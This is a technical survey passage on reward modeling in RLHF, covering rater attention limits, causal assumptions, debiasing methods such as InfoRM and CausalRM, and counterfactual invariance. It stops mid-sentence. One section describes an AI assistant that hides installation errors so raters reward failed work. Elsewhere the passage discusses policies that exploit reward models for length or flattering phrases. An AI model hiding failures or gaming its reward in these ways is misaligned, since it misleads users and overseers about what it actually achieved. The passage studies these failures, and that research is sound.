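Raters can also fail to notice a difference that they would care about. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

$$\eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention that the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a liking for a familiar format. Both $\beta$ and $\eta$ can vary from pair to pair. An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that raters don't see. A Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in quality.

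Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if the majority is right about every pair. In an example from Xing, raters who thought carefully would give answers A, B and C values of 2, 1 and 0. At one strength of the effect, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%, because C's faults are obvious next to B. After 100 comparisons of each pair, A has 120 wins, B has 128 and C has 52. The Bradley–Terry fit depends only on the win totals, so it ranks B first.

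More labels don't correct this error, and low attention makes even a single pair expensive to judge. Suppose there is no default, $\beta$ is known, and $\Delta$ is either $\delta$ or $-\delta$. To say which, with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, one needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{2(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta\delta\,\tanh(\beta\delta/2)}$$

independent labels. For $\delta = 1$ and a 5% error rate, this means at least 4 labels when $\beta = 1$ and at least 325 when $\beta = 0.1$. If $\beta = 0$, no number is enough.

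Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena. Uneven attention tends to produce circular preferences, and the circular part made up 4.2% of the votes' log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. Pooling voters with different tastes could also cause the difference.

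A second data set suggests that response times could partly remedy this. In the experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. Xing therefore suggests that annotation platforms release the response times they typically record. Response times may help less with hidden flaws, because a rater who never notices a wrong dose has no reason to hesitate.

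### What causal assumptions add

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists assumptions borrowed from the statistics of medical trials. The prompt and the two answers correspond to the treatment, and the label corresponds to the outcome. The aim is to predict which answer a rater would choose if the texts were different.

| Assumption | Meaning | How it can fail |
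|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded label is the choice that the rater would make for the pair shown | The interface mixes up the two answers |
| Unconfoundedness | Nothing unrecorded affects both the texts that raters see and what they prefer | Medical experts ask about niche topics and also like technical answers |
| Latent sufficiency | A limited set of features captures everything in the texts that affects the rewards | The features leave out tone |
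| Latent positivity | Every combination of those features can occur | Complete answers are hardly ever short |

The standard theory requires positivity for the treatments themselves, meaning that every possible prompt and pair of answers must have some chance of appearing. No data set comes close to covering them all, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work with features instead.

They tested what happens when positivity nearly fails by training Bradley–Terry models on labels from a known rule that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness. They then tested the models on pairs in which the two qualities were negatively correlated. Accuracy was 64.5% when the qualities were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would hardly have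 revealed the problem. The actual correlation in UltraFeedback, the data set they used, is 0.63.

They also simulated two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt in training, all three model designs scored below 55% on the other type. The best design, which discouraged the model from encoding which group had rated a text, helped considerably when the groups' prompts overlapped somewhat.

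With these assumptions, a developer can find out whether length itself won votes or merely accompanied the missing step in the cooking answers. But if adding praise wins votes, then praise has a causal effect on the label, and a model that satisfies every assumption will reproduce that effect. Causal methods can separate a coincidence from an influence on raters, but they can't determine whether the influence is legitimate.

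### Naming the unwanted feature

A developer who has decided that a feature is unwanted can build that decision into the method. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems about when this works.

One theorem applies when the developer can measure a stand-in $S$ for the unwanted feature, such as an answer's length. Ng and colleagues assume that hidden variables generate each text and that the text determines those variables. Some of them, $Z_S$, depend on $S$, and the rest, $Z_C$, are independent of it. The crucial assumption is that any event whose occurrence depends on $Z_S$ has different probabilities for at least two values of $S$.

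The developer then trains a model that reproduces the distribution of texts at every value of $S$ and keeps one part of its representation independent of $S$. By the theorem, this part contains exactly the information in $Z_C$, though possibly in a different form. If it also depended on $Z_S$, the probability of some event defined by it would change with $S$, so it would not be independent of $S$. The method therefore keeps the part of the text that is ancillary for the unwanted feature.

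In practice, Ng and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the text from them. A penalty discourages dependence between $S$ and the numbers that represent $Z_C$. A Bradley–Terry reward model takes only those numbers as input. On synthetic data, the true and recovered variables predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

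They also ran two tests on text. To test sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to some answers so that in training the phrase usually accompanied a correct answer. The other test used shoe reviews in which positive ones mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. They then weakened or reversed these links and recorded each model's lowest accuracy.

| Reward model | Sycophancy | Shoe reviews |
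|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Earlier method with an invariance penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The method was clearly the most robust of the four, but 0.63 is not far above chance. The theorem also may not explain the gain. If half of the users' opinions in the sycophancy data are right, 80% of the training answers with the phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness then depends on the phrase, so if $S$ records the phrase, the theorem assigns correctness to $Z_S$, the part the method removes.

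This would be a problem in ordinary preference data too. If longer cooking answers more often include the missing step, the step is not independent of length, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will be kept. The same problem arises with agreement when users are usually right. The guarantee is most useful when the unwanted feature varies independently of everything that people value. A developer may have to edit answers to achieve this.

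### Using disagreement among raters

Ng and colleagues' other theorem relies on several raters who respond to different features, instead of a measured stand-in. Suppose one rater responds to accuracy, completeness, length and a confident tone, and another to accuracy, completeness and flattery. The theorem gives conditions under which a developer can recover the features they share, here accuracy and completeness, without knowing any of the features in advance.

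Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of some of the hidden features, plus noise. The texts must vary in every direction of the feature space, and so must the raters' weights, with no coincidental cancellations. To conclude that the shared features are the wanted ones, Ng and colleagues must also assume that every rater responds to every wanted feature and that no unwanted feature influences every rater. They acknowledge that a spurious factor common to all raters "would be indistinguishable from a true causal one".

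This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. It treats what raters have in common as value and everything else as bias, and both parts can be wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that annotators tend to choose the longer answer across several ways of collecting preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions may make raters' judgments correlated. If all raters trust confident answers because they have no time to check them, the method will treat confidence as a value. And if only one rater is a nurse and notices that an answer lacks a warning about a drug interaction, the method will discard that judgment because the other raters don't share it.

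Adding raters helps with the first problem only if the new ones don't share the common bias, so a developer would do better to vary working conditions than to just hire more people. The theorem also treats each rater's numerical reward as data, whereas preference labels record only comparisons. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a measured stand-in, so we don't know how well this one works on real raters.

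### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters who have good values and dislike flattery can still reward the wrong thing if they don't see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. A rater who sees a log without errors has to guess whether the installation worked.

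Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0, and the rater believes that 80% of installations with a clean log succeed. The rater then values a clean log at 8.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Fails and shows the error | 0 | 0 |
| Fails and hides the error | 0 | 8 |
| Succeeds with a short, clean log | 10 | 8 |
| Succeeds and adds a long proof that costs the user 1 in time | 9 | 9 |

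Ordinary RLHF learns the right-hand column, so it rewards hiding errors and rewards the tedious proof over the short log, even though the log is better for the user. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, though the policy need not intend to deceive anyone, and the second overjustification. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward but not for the true one must show at least one of these failures.

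A developer who knows what the rater believes can sometimes work backwards. Let success be worth $s$, a hidden failure $h$ and a visible failure 0. The labels show that a clean log is worth 8, so

$$0.8\,s + 0.2\,h = 8$$

This equation allows $s = 10$ and $h = 0$, but also $s = h = 8$, in which case the rater wouldn't mind hidden failures. If the rater also judges some logs that prove success without any downside for the user, we can infer from the labels that $s = 10$ and therefore $h = 0$. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, labels combined with a known belief leave some rewards indistinguishable. In some settings these rewards differ only by a harmless constant, but in others they differ enough to allow arbitrarily bad policies.

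Nobody knows a rater's beliefs this precisely. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a broader model that covers the rater's true beliefs works just as well. The paper proposes building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. This would require a simple translation between the AI model's concepts and the rater's, and so far there is only indirect evidence that one exists.

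## Does a minimal summary become invariant by itself?

Naming every unwanted feature in advance is difficult, so it would help if a reward model dropped such features automatically. One approach is to compress each answer until only the information that predicts the ratings remains. Two theorems, one from classical statistics and one from machine learning, give conditions under which such a summary is independent of irrelevant features, but length and flattery usually fail the conditions of both.

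### Basu's theorem

In 1955 Basu proved that a boundedly complete sufficient statistic is independent of every ancillary statistic. A statistic is complete if no non-constant function of it has the same average for every value of the target, and boundedly complete if this holds for all bounded functions. For example, the result of one coin toss is complete when the chance of heads $p$ can be anything between 0 and 1. A function that equals $g(1)$ for heads and $g(0)$ for tails has the average $p\,g(1) + (1-p)\,g(0)$, which changes with $p$ unless $g(1) = g(0)$.

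The proof is short. Let $T$ be the sufficient statistic, $A$ an ancillary one and $B$ any set of values that $A$ might take. Then

$$P(A \in B) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[P(A \in B \mid T)\right]$$

The left side does not depend on $\theta$ because $A$ is ancillary. The conditional probability inside the brackets does not depend on $\theta$ either, because $T$ is sufficient, so it is a function of $T$ alone. This function lies between 0 and 1 and has the same average for every $\theta$. By completeness it must be constant, so learning $T$ never changes the probability that $A$ is in $B$.

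The standard example is a set of measurements with normally distributed errors of known spread. Their average is complete and sufficient for the true value, and their sample variance is ancillary, so the two are independent. The readings 10.0 and 10.9 are therefore as informative about the true value as 10.4 and 10.5. With the uniform errors of Welch's example, however, the first pair was nine times as precise.

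Without completeness, the conclusion can fail even for a minimal sufficient statistic. In Welch's example, that statistic consists of the midpoint and the range. The range averages 1/3 whatever the true value is, so the minimal summary contains an ancillary statistic. The same happens when a coin toss decides whether an expert or a hurried rater judges a comparison, because the minimal summary includes the rater's identity. Basu's theorem does not apply to either summary.

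Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only independence across a population, not that a score stays the same under an edit. In the egg example, if users are right half the time, correctness and agreement are independent, but changing the answer from "yes" to "no" changes both.

### Do learned embeddings filter out ancillary information?

Akdemir applies Basu's theorem to neural networks. An encoder turns each observation into $m$ numbers and averages them over the data set, and a decoder uses the averages to predict the log-likelihood at any value of the target. Akdemir claims that such a network automatically filters out ancillary information, without any penalty for keeping it.

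The theorem behind this claim is much narrower. It covers exponential families, which include the normal distribution and Bradley–Terry models with fixed features. The embedding must have the same number of dimensions as the target has parameters, and the decoder must reproduce the log-likelihood without error. The embedding is then a one-to-one function of a complete sufficient statistic, so by Basu's theorem it is independent of every ancillary statistic.

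The recommended training loss can work against this result. For $n$ measurements with normal errors of standard deviation 1, the log-likelihood per measurement is

$$\frac{1}{n}\log L(\theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\bar x - \theta)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

where $\bar x$ is the average and $s^2$ the average squared distance from it. The term with $s^2$ is ancillary, but the network has to predict it too. The readings 10.0 and 10.9 have the same average as 10.4 and 10.5, yet their log-likelihoods per measurement differ by 0.1 at every $\theta$. A network that matches both exactly must keep $s^2$, the very thing that it should filter out. Akdemir also describes a loss based on differences between the log-likelihoods at two values of $\theta$, in which $s^2$ cancels, but prefers the other one because some methods of model selection need the absolute likelihood.

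Even with the difference-based loss, an embedding with spare capacity can also encode $s^2$ without increasing the loss. Outside exponential families, there may be no exact summary of fixed size. For the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, the error in Akdemir's experiment fell from 1.36 with one quantile to 0.54 with eight, and in theory no fixed number of quantiles can bring it to zero. Akdemir also built the embeddings in the normal and Cauchy experiments by hand from known statistics. In a third experiment, a network learned the embedding, and its log-likelihoods had a correlation of 0.987 with the true ones, but no experiment measured whether an embedding was independent of an ancillary statistic. A more basic problem for reward modeling is that training requires exact likelihoods, and nobody can write down the likelihood of a text given its quality.

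### A bound on how much a summary reveals about a nuisance

Machine learning has a counterpart to Basu's theorem that doesn't need a list of parameters. It uses mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which is the average number of bits that learning $a$ provides about $b$. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, consider a summary $z$ of an input $x$ that a network uses to predict a label $y$. They call $z$ sufficient if $I(z;y) = I(x;y)$, and minimal if $I(z;x)$ is the smallest possible among sufficient summaries. A nuisance $n$ is anything that affects the input but is independent of the label. If $z$ is sufficient and depends on $n$ only through $x$, then

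$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y)$$

The summary can reveal no more about the nuisance than the information it keeps about the input beyond what the input provides about the label. The bound follows from three steps:

$$I(z;x) \;\ge\; I(z;n) + I(z;y \mid n) \;\ge\; I(z;n) + I(z;y) \;=\; I(z;n) + I(x;y)$$

A summary can't contain more information about the nuisance and the label together than it does about the text it came from. Because the nuisance is independent of the label, knowing the nuisance can't make the summary less informative about the label. The final equality follows from the definition of sufficiency.

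Suppose an answer about how long to boil an egg is equally likely to give the right time or a wrong one, and an independent coin toss decides whether someone pads it. The label records whether the time is right. A summary that records both whether the time is right and whether the answer is padded keeps 2 bits. Predicting the label takes only 1, so the bound allows the other to be about padding. If the summary records only whether the time is right, it keeps just the bit needed for the label and can't reveal anything about padding.

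This works perfectly because the text determines the label. Achille and Soatto show that when it doesn't, the link between minimality and invariance holds only up to a residual that can be as large as the remaining uncertainty about the label, $H(y \mid x)$. They treat this residual as usually negligible, which is reasonable when the label is the object in a photograph, but raters disagree far more often. For the expert and the hurried rater, let $y$ be which answer is better and let $x$ be the recorded choice together with the rater's identity. The minimal summary must keep both parts of $x$, which takes 2 bits, but together they supply only 0.37 bits about $y$. The bound therefore allows the summary to contain up to 1.63 bits about nuisances, and it contains 1 bit about one of them, the rater's identity.

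Developers can't usually find a minimal sufficient summary exactly, so they train towards one. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, chooses the summary that minimizes

$$H(y \mid z) + \beta\, I(z;x)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the summary. The second is a penalty of $\beta$ for each bit the summary keeps about the input. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient in RLHF.) As $\beta$ approaches zero, the solution approaches a minimal sufficient summary. With a larger $\beta$, the summary also loses weakly relevant information.

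Suppose the only clue to a rater's choice is which of two answers is longer, and the longer one wins 70% of the time. Keeping that one bit reduces uncertainty about the label by 0.12 bits, so the bottleneck keeps it if the penalty for doing so is 0.1. If the only clue were instead which answer includes a safety warning, and that answer won 60% of the time, the reduction would be 0.03 bits and the bottleneck would drop the clue. The bottleneck selects features by how well they predict the labels, regardless of whether they should affect them.

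### Why length is not a nuisance in this sense

The bound covers only nuisances that are independent of the label, and length rarely is. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive answers, which take more words. Whether a minimal summary keeps length depends on why length predicts the label.

Suppose every pair contains two answers about eggs, one with the right time and one with a wrong time, and the right one is longer in 70% of pairs. The figures below show how often an answer wins, depending on its length.

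| Situation | Answer in question | Wins if longer | Wins if shorter | Minimal summary keeps length? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters judge only the time, and the model can read it | The right one | 90% | 90% | No |
| Raters judge the time and also like length | The right one | 95% | 80% | Yes |
| Raters judge only the time, and the model's check is right 80% of the time | The one that the check favors | 82% | 61% | Yes |

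When raters judge only the time, the longer answer wins 66% of comparisons, so length is not independent of the label. But as in the earlier egg example, length adds no information about the label once the time is known, so the minimal summary leaves it out. The scores are still correlated with length because the right answer is usually the longer one, and a penalty that made them independent of length would remove some of the model's information about the time.

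When raters prefer longer answers as well as correct ones, a summary without length predicts their choices less well, so a sufficient summary has to include length. In the Bradley–Terry scores that match the table exactly, right answers score 2.17 higher than wrong ones, and longer answers score 0.78 higher than shorter ones. Compression can't reduce the 0.78 gap without making the summary insufficient for the labels.

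When the model's check is unreliable, length is useful as a stand-in. The answer the check favors is right 90% of the time when it is the longer one, but only 63% of the time when it is the shorter one. The fitted model rewards padding even though the raters have no bias here.

A biased rater and a weak check can be indistinguishable to the model. A rater who liked length could produce the figures 82% and 61% even if the model's check were perfect. The remedies differ, because a better reader would fix the weak check but leave the rater's taste for length in place. An information bottleneck can't determine which remedy is needed.

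### InfoRM: one compressed summary

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, brought the information bottleneck to reward models. Their network turns each answer into a latent summary $S$ and computes the score from $S$ alone. With $X$ for the texts and $Y$ for the preference label, it maximizes

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

Because the summary depends on the label only through the texts, the penalized quantity $I(X;S \mid Y)$ equals $I(X;S) - I(S;Y)$. For a sufficient summary, this is the right-hand side of Achille and Soatto's bound. In practice, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent number and draws the number at random, and a KL penalty increases as the number's distribution departs from a standard normal. A number that follows the standard normal distribution for every text incurs no penalty and carries no information.

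Miao and colleagues tested whether this helped by using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labeled the training pairs, and in one version they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement. They then trained a policy against each learned reward model and tracked the gold score. With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the learned score kept rising late in training while the gold score fell, and label noise made this worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without noise.

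Randomly reversed labels are a favorable test for compression, because a network can fit them only by memorizing accidental details, which compression discourages. Length is a consistent pattern that takes few bits to encode, so compression may not remove it. The design also can't reveal a length bias that the gold model shares, because it treats the gold model's scores as real quality.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) also use the latent summary to detect and discourage answers that exploit the reward model. Across four language models and 15 data sets, these answers were outliers, far from the policy's answers before reinforcement learning. The researchers measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance in each direction by the normal spread in that direction. They penalize this distance during training and use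 the share of answers with a p-value below, for instance, 0.01 as a warning sign. But the distance only measures how unusual an answer is, so it could miss padding that was already common before reinforcement learning, and it could flag a policy that had learned something new and useful.

### CausalRM: separating wanted from unwanted factors

A single compressed summary can still mix length with quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the summary in two. Its model, CausalRM, maps the language model's embedding of a prompt and answer to 128 "causal" numbers and 512 "non-causal" ones. The score depends only on the causal part. A decoder must reconstruct the original embedding from both parts together, so the non-causal part can hold what the causal part leaves out. KL penalties compress each part.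 A second scoring layer, the adversary, is trained to predict the preference label from the non-causal part. Training reverses the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make those predictions worse.

This design separates features by whether they predict the labels, regardless of whether they are legitimate, so nothing in it directs length to the non-causal part. If length predicts the labels, the adversary can use it, so training pushes length out of that part. The decoder still needs length to reconstruct the embedding, so the causal part has to carry it. This pressure may be weak in practice, because Yang and colleagues give reconstruction a weight of only 0.001.

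The results are better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on mathematics and dialogue. They compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model, with InfoRM, and with GoalRM, an earlier method that learns by contrasting preferred and rejected answers. The first three columns below are averages over benchmarks that differ from the training data. For the last column, they replaced only the final answer of a correct mathematics solution with a wrong one.

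| Reward model | Mathematics pairs ranked correctly | Dialogue pairs ranked correctly | Problems the trained policy solves | Score falls after the wrong edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 59.7% | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 60.7% | 88.5% | 70.1% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 59.8% | 49.9% | 29.1% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 62.3% | 89.6% | 86.1% |

The policy solved 80.0% of the problems before reinforcement learning, so training against InfoRM made it much worse. Yang and colleagues found that the trained policy often wrote truncated solutions without a final answer in the required format. This may be because InfoRM's score often did not fall when a correct final answer was changed to a wrong one (last column), so its summary had apparently lost much of the most important information in the text. On ordinary pairs, InfoRM ranked answers about as well as the other baselines, presumably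 because a correct answer usually comes with other signs of a good solution.

InfoRM's KL penalty may have been too strong. It ran with the recommended weight of 0.1, while CausalRM used 0.001 and lost accuracy at 0.01. In the main ablation, Yang and colleagues replaced the two-part summary with a single one, and accuracy fell by 4.0 points on mathematics pairs like those in training and by 3.1 points on the other benchmarks. The single-summary model has exactly the same accuracies as InfoRM on all seven mathematics benchmarks, so it is probably the same model with the same strong penalty. The ablation therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from splitting the summary.

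Removing the adversary lowered performance by 3.1 points on the familiar mathematics pairs and 4.1 on the other benchmarks. Removing the KL penalty on the causal part, the one required by the theory of minimal summaries, lowered it by 2.8 and 4.5 points. Removing the penalty on the non-causal part lowered it by 6.1 and 4.0 points, even though the score never uses that part directly. Removing both penalties lowered it by 9.7 and 11.0 points. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more stable training in general.

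To measure sensitivity to length, Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred mathematics solutions by length and compared the average score in each group. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.13 without the adversary and 0.14 for the single summary. The baselines mostly gave longer solutions lower scores, the opposite of the usual bias. The comparison is indirect because it uses solutions to different problems, and preference labels don't determine the score's level on each prompt. The averages could be similar across lengths even if length biased the scores of two answers to the same problem.

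The test of "sycophantic" phrasing is more direct, although the added phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", doesn't agree with any claim. The researchers added it to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training, and to 30% of both in the test data. Accuracy on the familiar type of dialogue fell from 70.6% to 59.2% for the ordinary model, from 70.8% to 66.8% for InfoRM and from 72.3% to 70.6% for CausalRM. In 42% of the test pairs, exactly one answer has the phrase. A model that always chose that answer, and was 70.6% accurate on the other pairs, would score about 62%, so the ordinary model seems to have relied on the phrase almost completely for those pairs.

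Minimal sufficiency can't explain CausalRM's success here. When only one of two training answers has the phrase, that answer is preferred 16 times out of 17. The phrase still predicts the label once content is accounted for, and a Bradley–Terry model that fitted the training labels perfectly would give it a bonus of $\ln 16$, or 2.77. A sufficient summary of the training data must therefore keep the phrase, just as it must keep length when raters like length. CausalRM was robust because its summary was not sufficient for those labels. Removing the KL penalty on the causal part barely changed the result on familiar dialogue, from 70.6% to 70.1%, whereas removing the adversary lowered it to 67.3%.

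Yang and colleagues also prove that a model can recover the wanted factors, up to relabeling, from data collected in several environments that differ only in their spurious features. The learned summary must be sufficient for the reward and have the same distribution in every environment. But CausalRM trains on preference pairs without environment labels, and nothing in its objective enforces the same distribution across environments. Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid because hidden variables are generally unidentifiable without assumptions, as Ng and colleagues note.

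### Separating what depends on the prompt

Another approach is to measure how much of a score depends on the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took answer pairs from a published reward model's training data and replaced their prompts with others from the same data set. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centered on their original values, so the model was largely scoring the answers without regard to the prompt. A standard training set does little to discourage this, because almost every pair of answers appears with only one prompt.

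Mao and colleagues write the score as a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answer, plus a prompt-related part. For two answers with score gap $\Delta r(x)$ on prompt $x$, they define the prompt-free gap $d$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - d\big)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where the average runs over the prompts that could have led to these two answers, weighted by how likely each is. Once $d$ is subtracted, neither answer is favored on average until one knows the prompt. A binary search finds $d$ without training another model.

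Suppose a reward model scores the same two answers, one long and one short, under two equally likely prompts, "Explain how to boil an egg" and "How long do I boil an egg? One sentence, please." The long answer scores 3 points higher than the short one on the first prompt and 1 point higher on the second. Then $d = 2$, and the prompt-related gaps are 1 and −1. The request for one sentence reduces the long answer's lead, but the general gap in its favor is large enough to keep it ahead.

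During training, Mao and colleagues favor pairs in which the preferred answer has a small or negative prompt-free advantage, and return the others to the pool for a limited number of later attempts. They tested this on a data set in which the longer answer was preferred in 80% of pairs. Ordinary training quickly produced a large prompt-free preference for length. A 1-billion-parameter reward model averaged 50.6% on RewardBench after ordinary training and 55.8% with their method.

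In another test, they added pairs that reversed the original labels and whose prompts ended with an instruction to be as short, or as long, as possible. Ordinary training on the mixture gave 46.4%, compared with 52.0% on the original pairs alone. The new method reached 51.6%, recovering most of the difference.

It also helped on ordinary preference data. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 300,000 pairs, the RewardBench average was 82%, compared with 72% for ordinary training and 77% for an earlier method that adds artificial pairs to the data. Mao and colleagues also used reward models trained on another data set to choose the best of 32 answers. The win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 45.1% to 48.3%, and the length-corrected win rate rose from 35.8% to 44.7%, so the policy's wins depended less on longer answers.

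However, a good reward model should have some prompt-free preferences. A dangerous drug dose, for example, is a fault under almost any prompt. Length can also be prompt-related, as when a user asks for a 500-word essay. The method leaves some room for prompt-free preferences, because it changes which pairs the model trains on and doesn't subtract the prompt-free part from the final score. Mao and colleagues also advise against using the prompt-related part alone as a score, but their reason is that real scores may not be a simple sum of the two parts, which would make the estimates inaccurate.

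## Invariance to a change in one feature

The methods in the previous section let the data determine what a score ignores. A developer who already knows which feature is unwanted can ask for something more direct: if that feature of an answer changes and nothing else does, the score should stay the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this counterfactual invariance. Let $Z$ be the feature and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had had the value $z$, all else being equal. A score $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, with probability one,

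$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } z'$$

This compares two versions of the same answer, but a data set normally contains only one of them. Researchers therefore often use conditions that they can check on ordinary data. Two of these are easy to confuse with invariance:

- **Overall independence**, $f(X) \perp Z$: scores have the same distribution among long answers as among short ones.
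- **Conditional independence**, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$: scores have the same distribution among long and short answers of equal quality $Y$.

### A perfect score can depend on length

Suppose half the answers in a pool are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones are long.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 20% |
| Incorrect | 15% | 35% |

A perfect score gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one. It averages 0.67 for long answers and 0.36 for short ones, so it violates overall independence. It satisfies conditional independence, because every correct answer gets 1 whatever its length. It is also counterfactually invariant, as long as padding doesn't make a correct answer incorrect.

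Forcing this score to be independent of length overall makes it less accurate. If scores have the same distribution at both lengths, any pass mark passes the same share of long and short answers, although 67% of the long ones and 36% of the short ones are correct. The least harmful option is to pass 36% of both. This fails 45% of the long correct answers, which are 13.6% of all answers.

A developer who wants only equal averages can subtract each group's average from the scores in that group. A correct answer then scores 0.33 if it is long and 0.64 if it is short. Padding an answer didn't change its original score, but it lowers the "debiased" score by 0.30.

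### Which condition follows from which causal structure

Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant score must satisfy one of the two independence conditions, and that how the data arose determines which one.

| How the data arose | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The label influences the text | A viewer rates a film and writes a review to explain the rating; the unwanted feature is the film's genre | Conditional independence |
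| The text influences the label, and a common cause links the label to the feature | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful; book reviews are more cheerful, and book buyers also vote "helpful" more often | Overall independence |
| The text influences the label, and selection links the label to the feature | A site keeps only the reviews that are cheerful or have many votes | Conditional independence, if the link is purely spurious |

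"Purely spurious" means that, given the feature and the part of the text it doesn't influence, the label is independent of the rest of the text.

An invariant score can use only the part of the text that the feature doesn't influence. When readers vote on reviews, and the votes and the feature share a common cause, nothing connects that part to the feature, so the score is independent of the feature. When the rating comes before the text, it shapes that part and is also associated with the feature, here the genre. The rating therefore connects the two, and the connection disappears among reviews with the same rating.

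Because raters read an answer before they label it, the theorem would call for overall independence in preference data if the part of the text that length doesn't influence were also statistically unrelated to length. In the pool above the two are related, perhaps because writers who know the answer also have more to say. Veitch and colleagues give this as their main limitation and warn that their procedure then discards more information than necessary. Ng and colleagues' method, which keeps only what is independent of a measured feature, has the same weakness.

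Using the wrong condition can also backfire in practice. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the ratings of clothing reviews after adding a meaningless marker to common words, turning "the" into "thexxxxx". The rating influences the text here, so the theorem calls for conditional independence. When they penalized violations of that condition, flipping the marker changed 1.4% of predictions. When they penalized violations of overall independence instead, the best result was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty reduced accuracy. In a test with real product reviews where the label again influenced the text, penalizing overall dependence made predictions more sensitive to edits than using no penalty.

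When $Z$ is a person's sex or race, fairness researchers call overall independence demographic parity, conditional independence equalized odds, and counterfactual invariance counterfactual fairness. They also use the word "sufficiency", but for a different condition, $Y \perp Z \mid f(X)$, which means that once the score is known, the group adds no information about the outcome. Such a score has to screen off only one feature, whereas a sufficient statistic screens off all the rest of the data. In the pool above, a score of 0.67 for every long answer and 0.36 for every short one is sufficient in the fairness sense because it reveals the length, even though it ignores everything the answers say.

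### Independence without invariance

A score can satisfy both independence conditions and still change whenever one feature is edited. Suppose that half of the answers are formal and half casual, at every length and every level of quality. A reward model adds a point to answers that are long and formal or short and casual. Half of the long answers and half of the short ones get the point, among both correct and incorrect answers. Yet padding a short answer into a long one without changing its tone raises or lowers its score by a point. Length and tone affect the score only in combination, like agreement and the user's correctness in the egg table.

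Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions guarantees any minimum probability that an edit leaves a yes-or-no score unchanged. They also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant scores are those that use nothing the feature influences. If the feature influences everything, only a constant score is invariant.

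Length influences almost everything else in an answer. If $X(30\text{ words})$ means what the writer would have produced under a 30-word limit, a medical answer may lose its warning about a drug interaction along with its padding. A score that is invariant in this sense has to ignore the warning. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant predictor leaves out such content even when it is useful in every setting. For a reward model, "the same answer at a different length" should therefore mean the same claims in more or fewer words.

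### A penalty on differences between groups of answers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, brought the independence conditions to reward models. They divide answers into $M$ bins by length, or by another unwanted feature, and add to the usual Bradley–Terry loss the penalty

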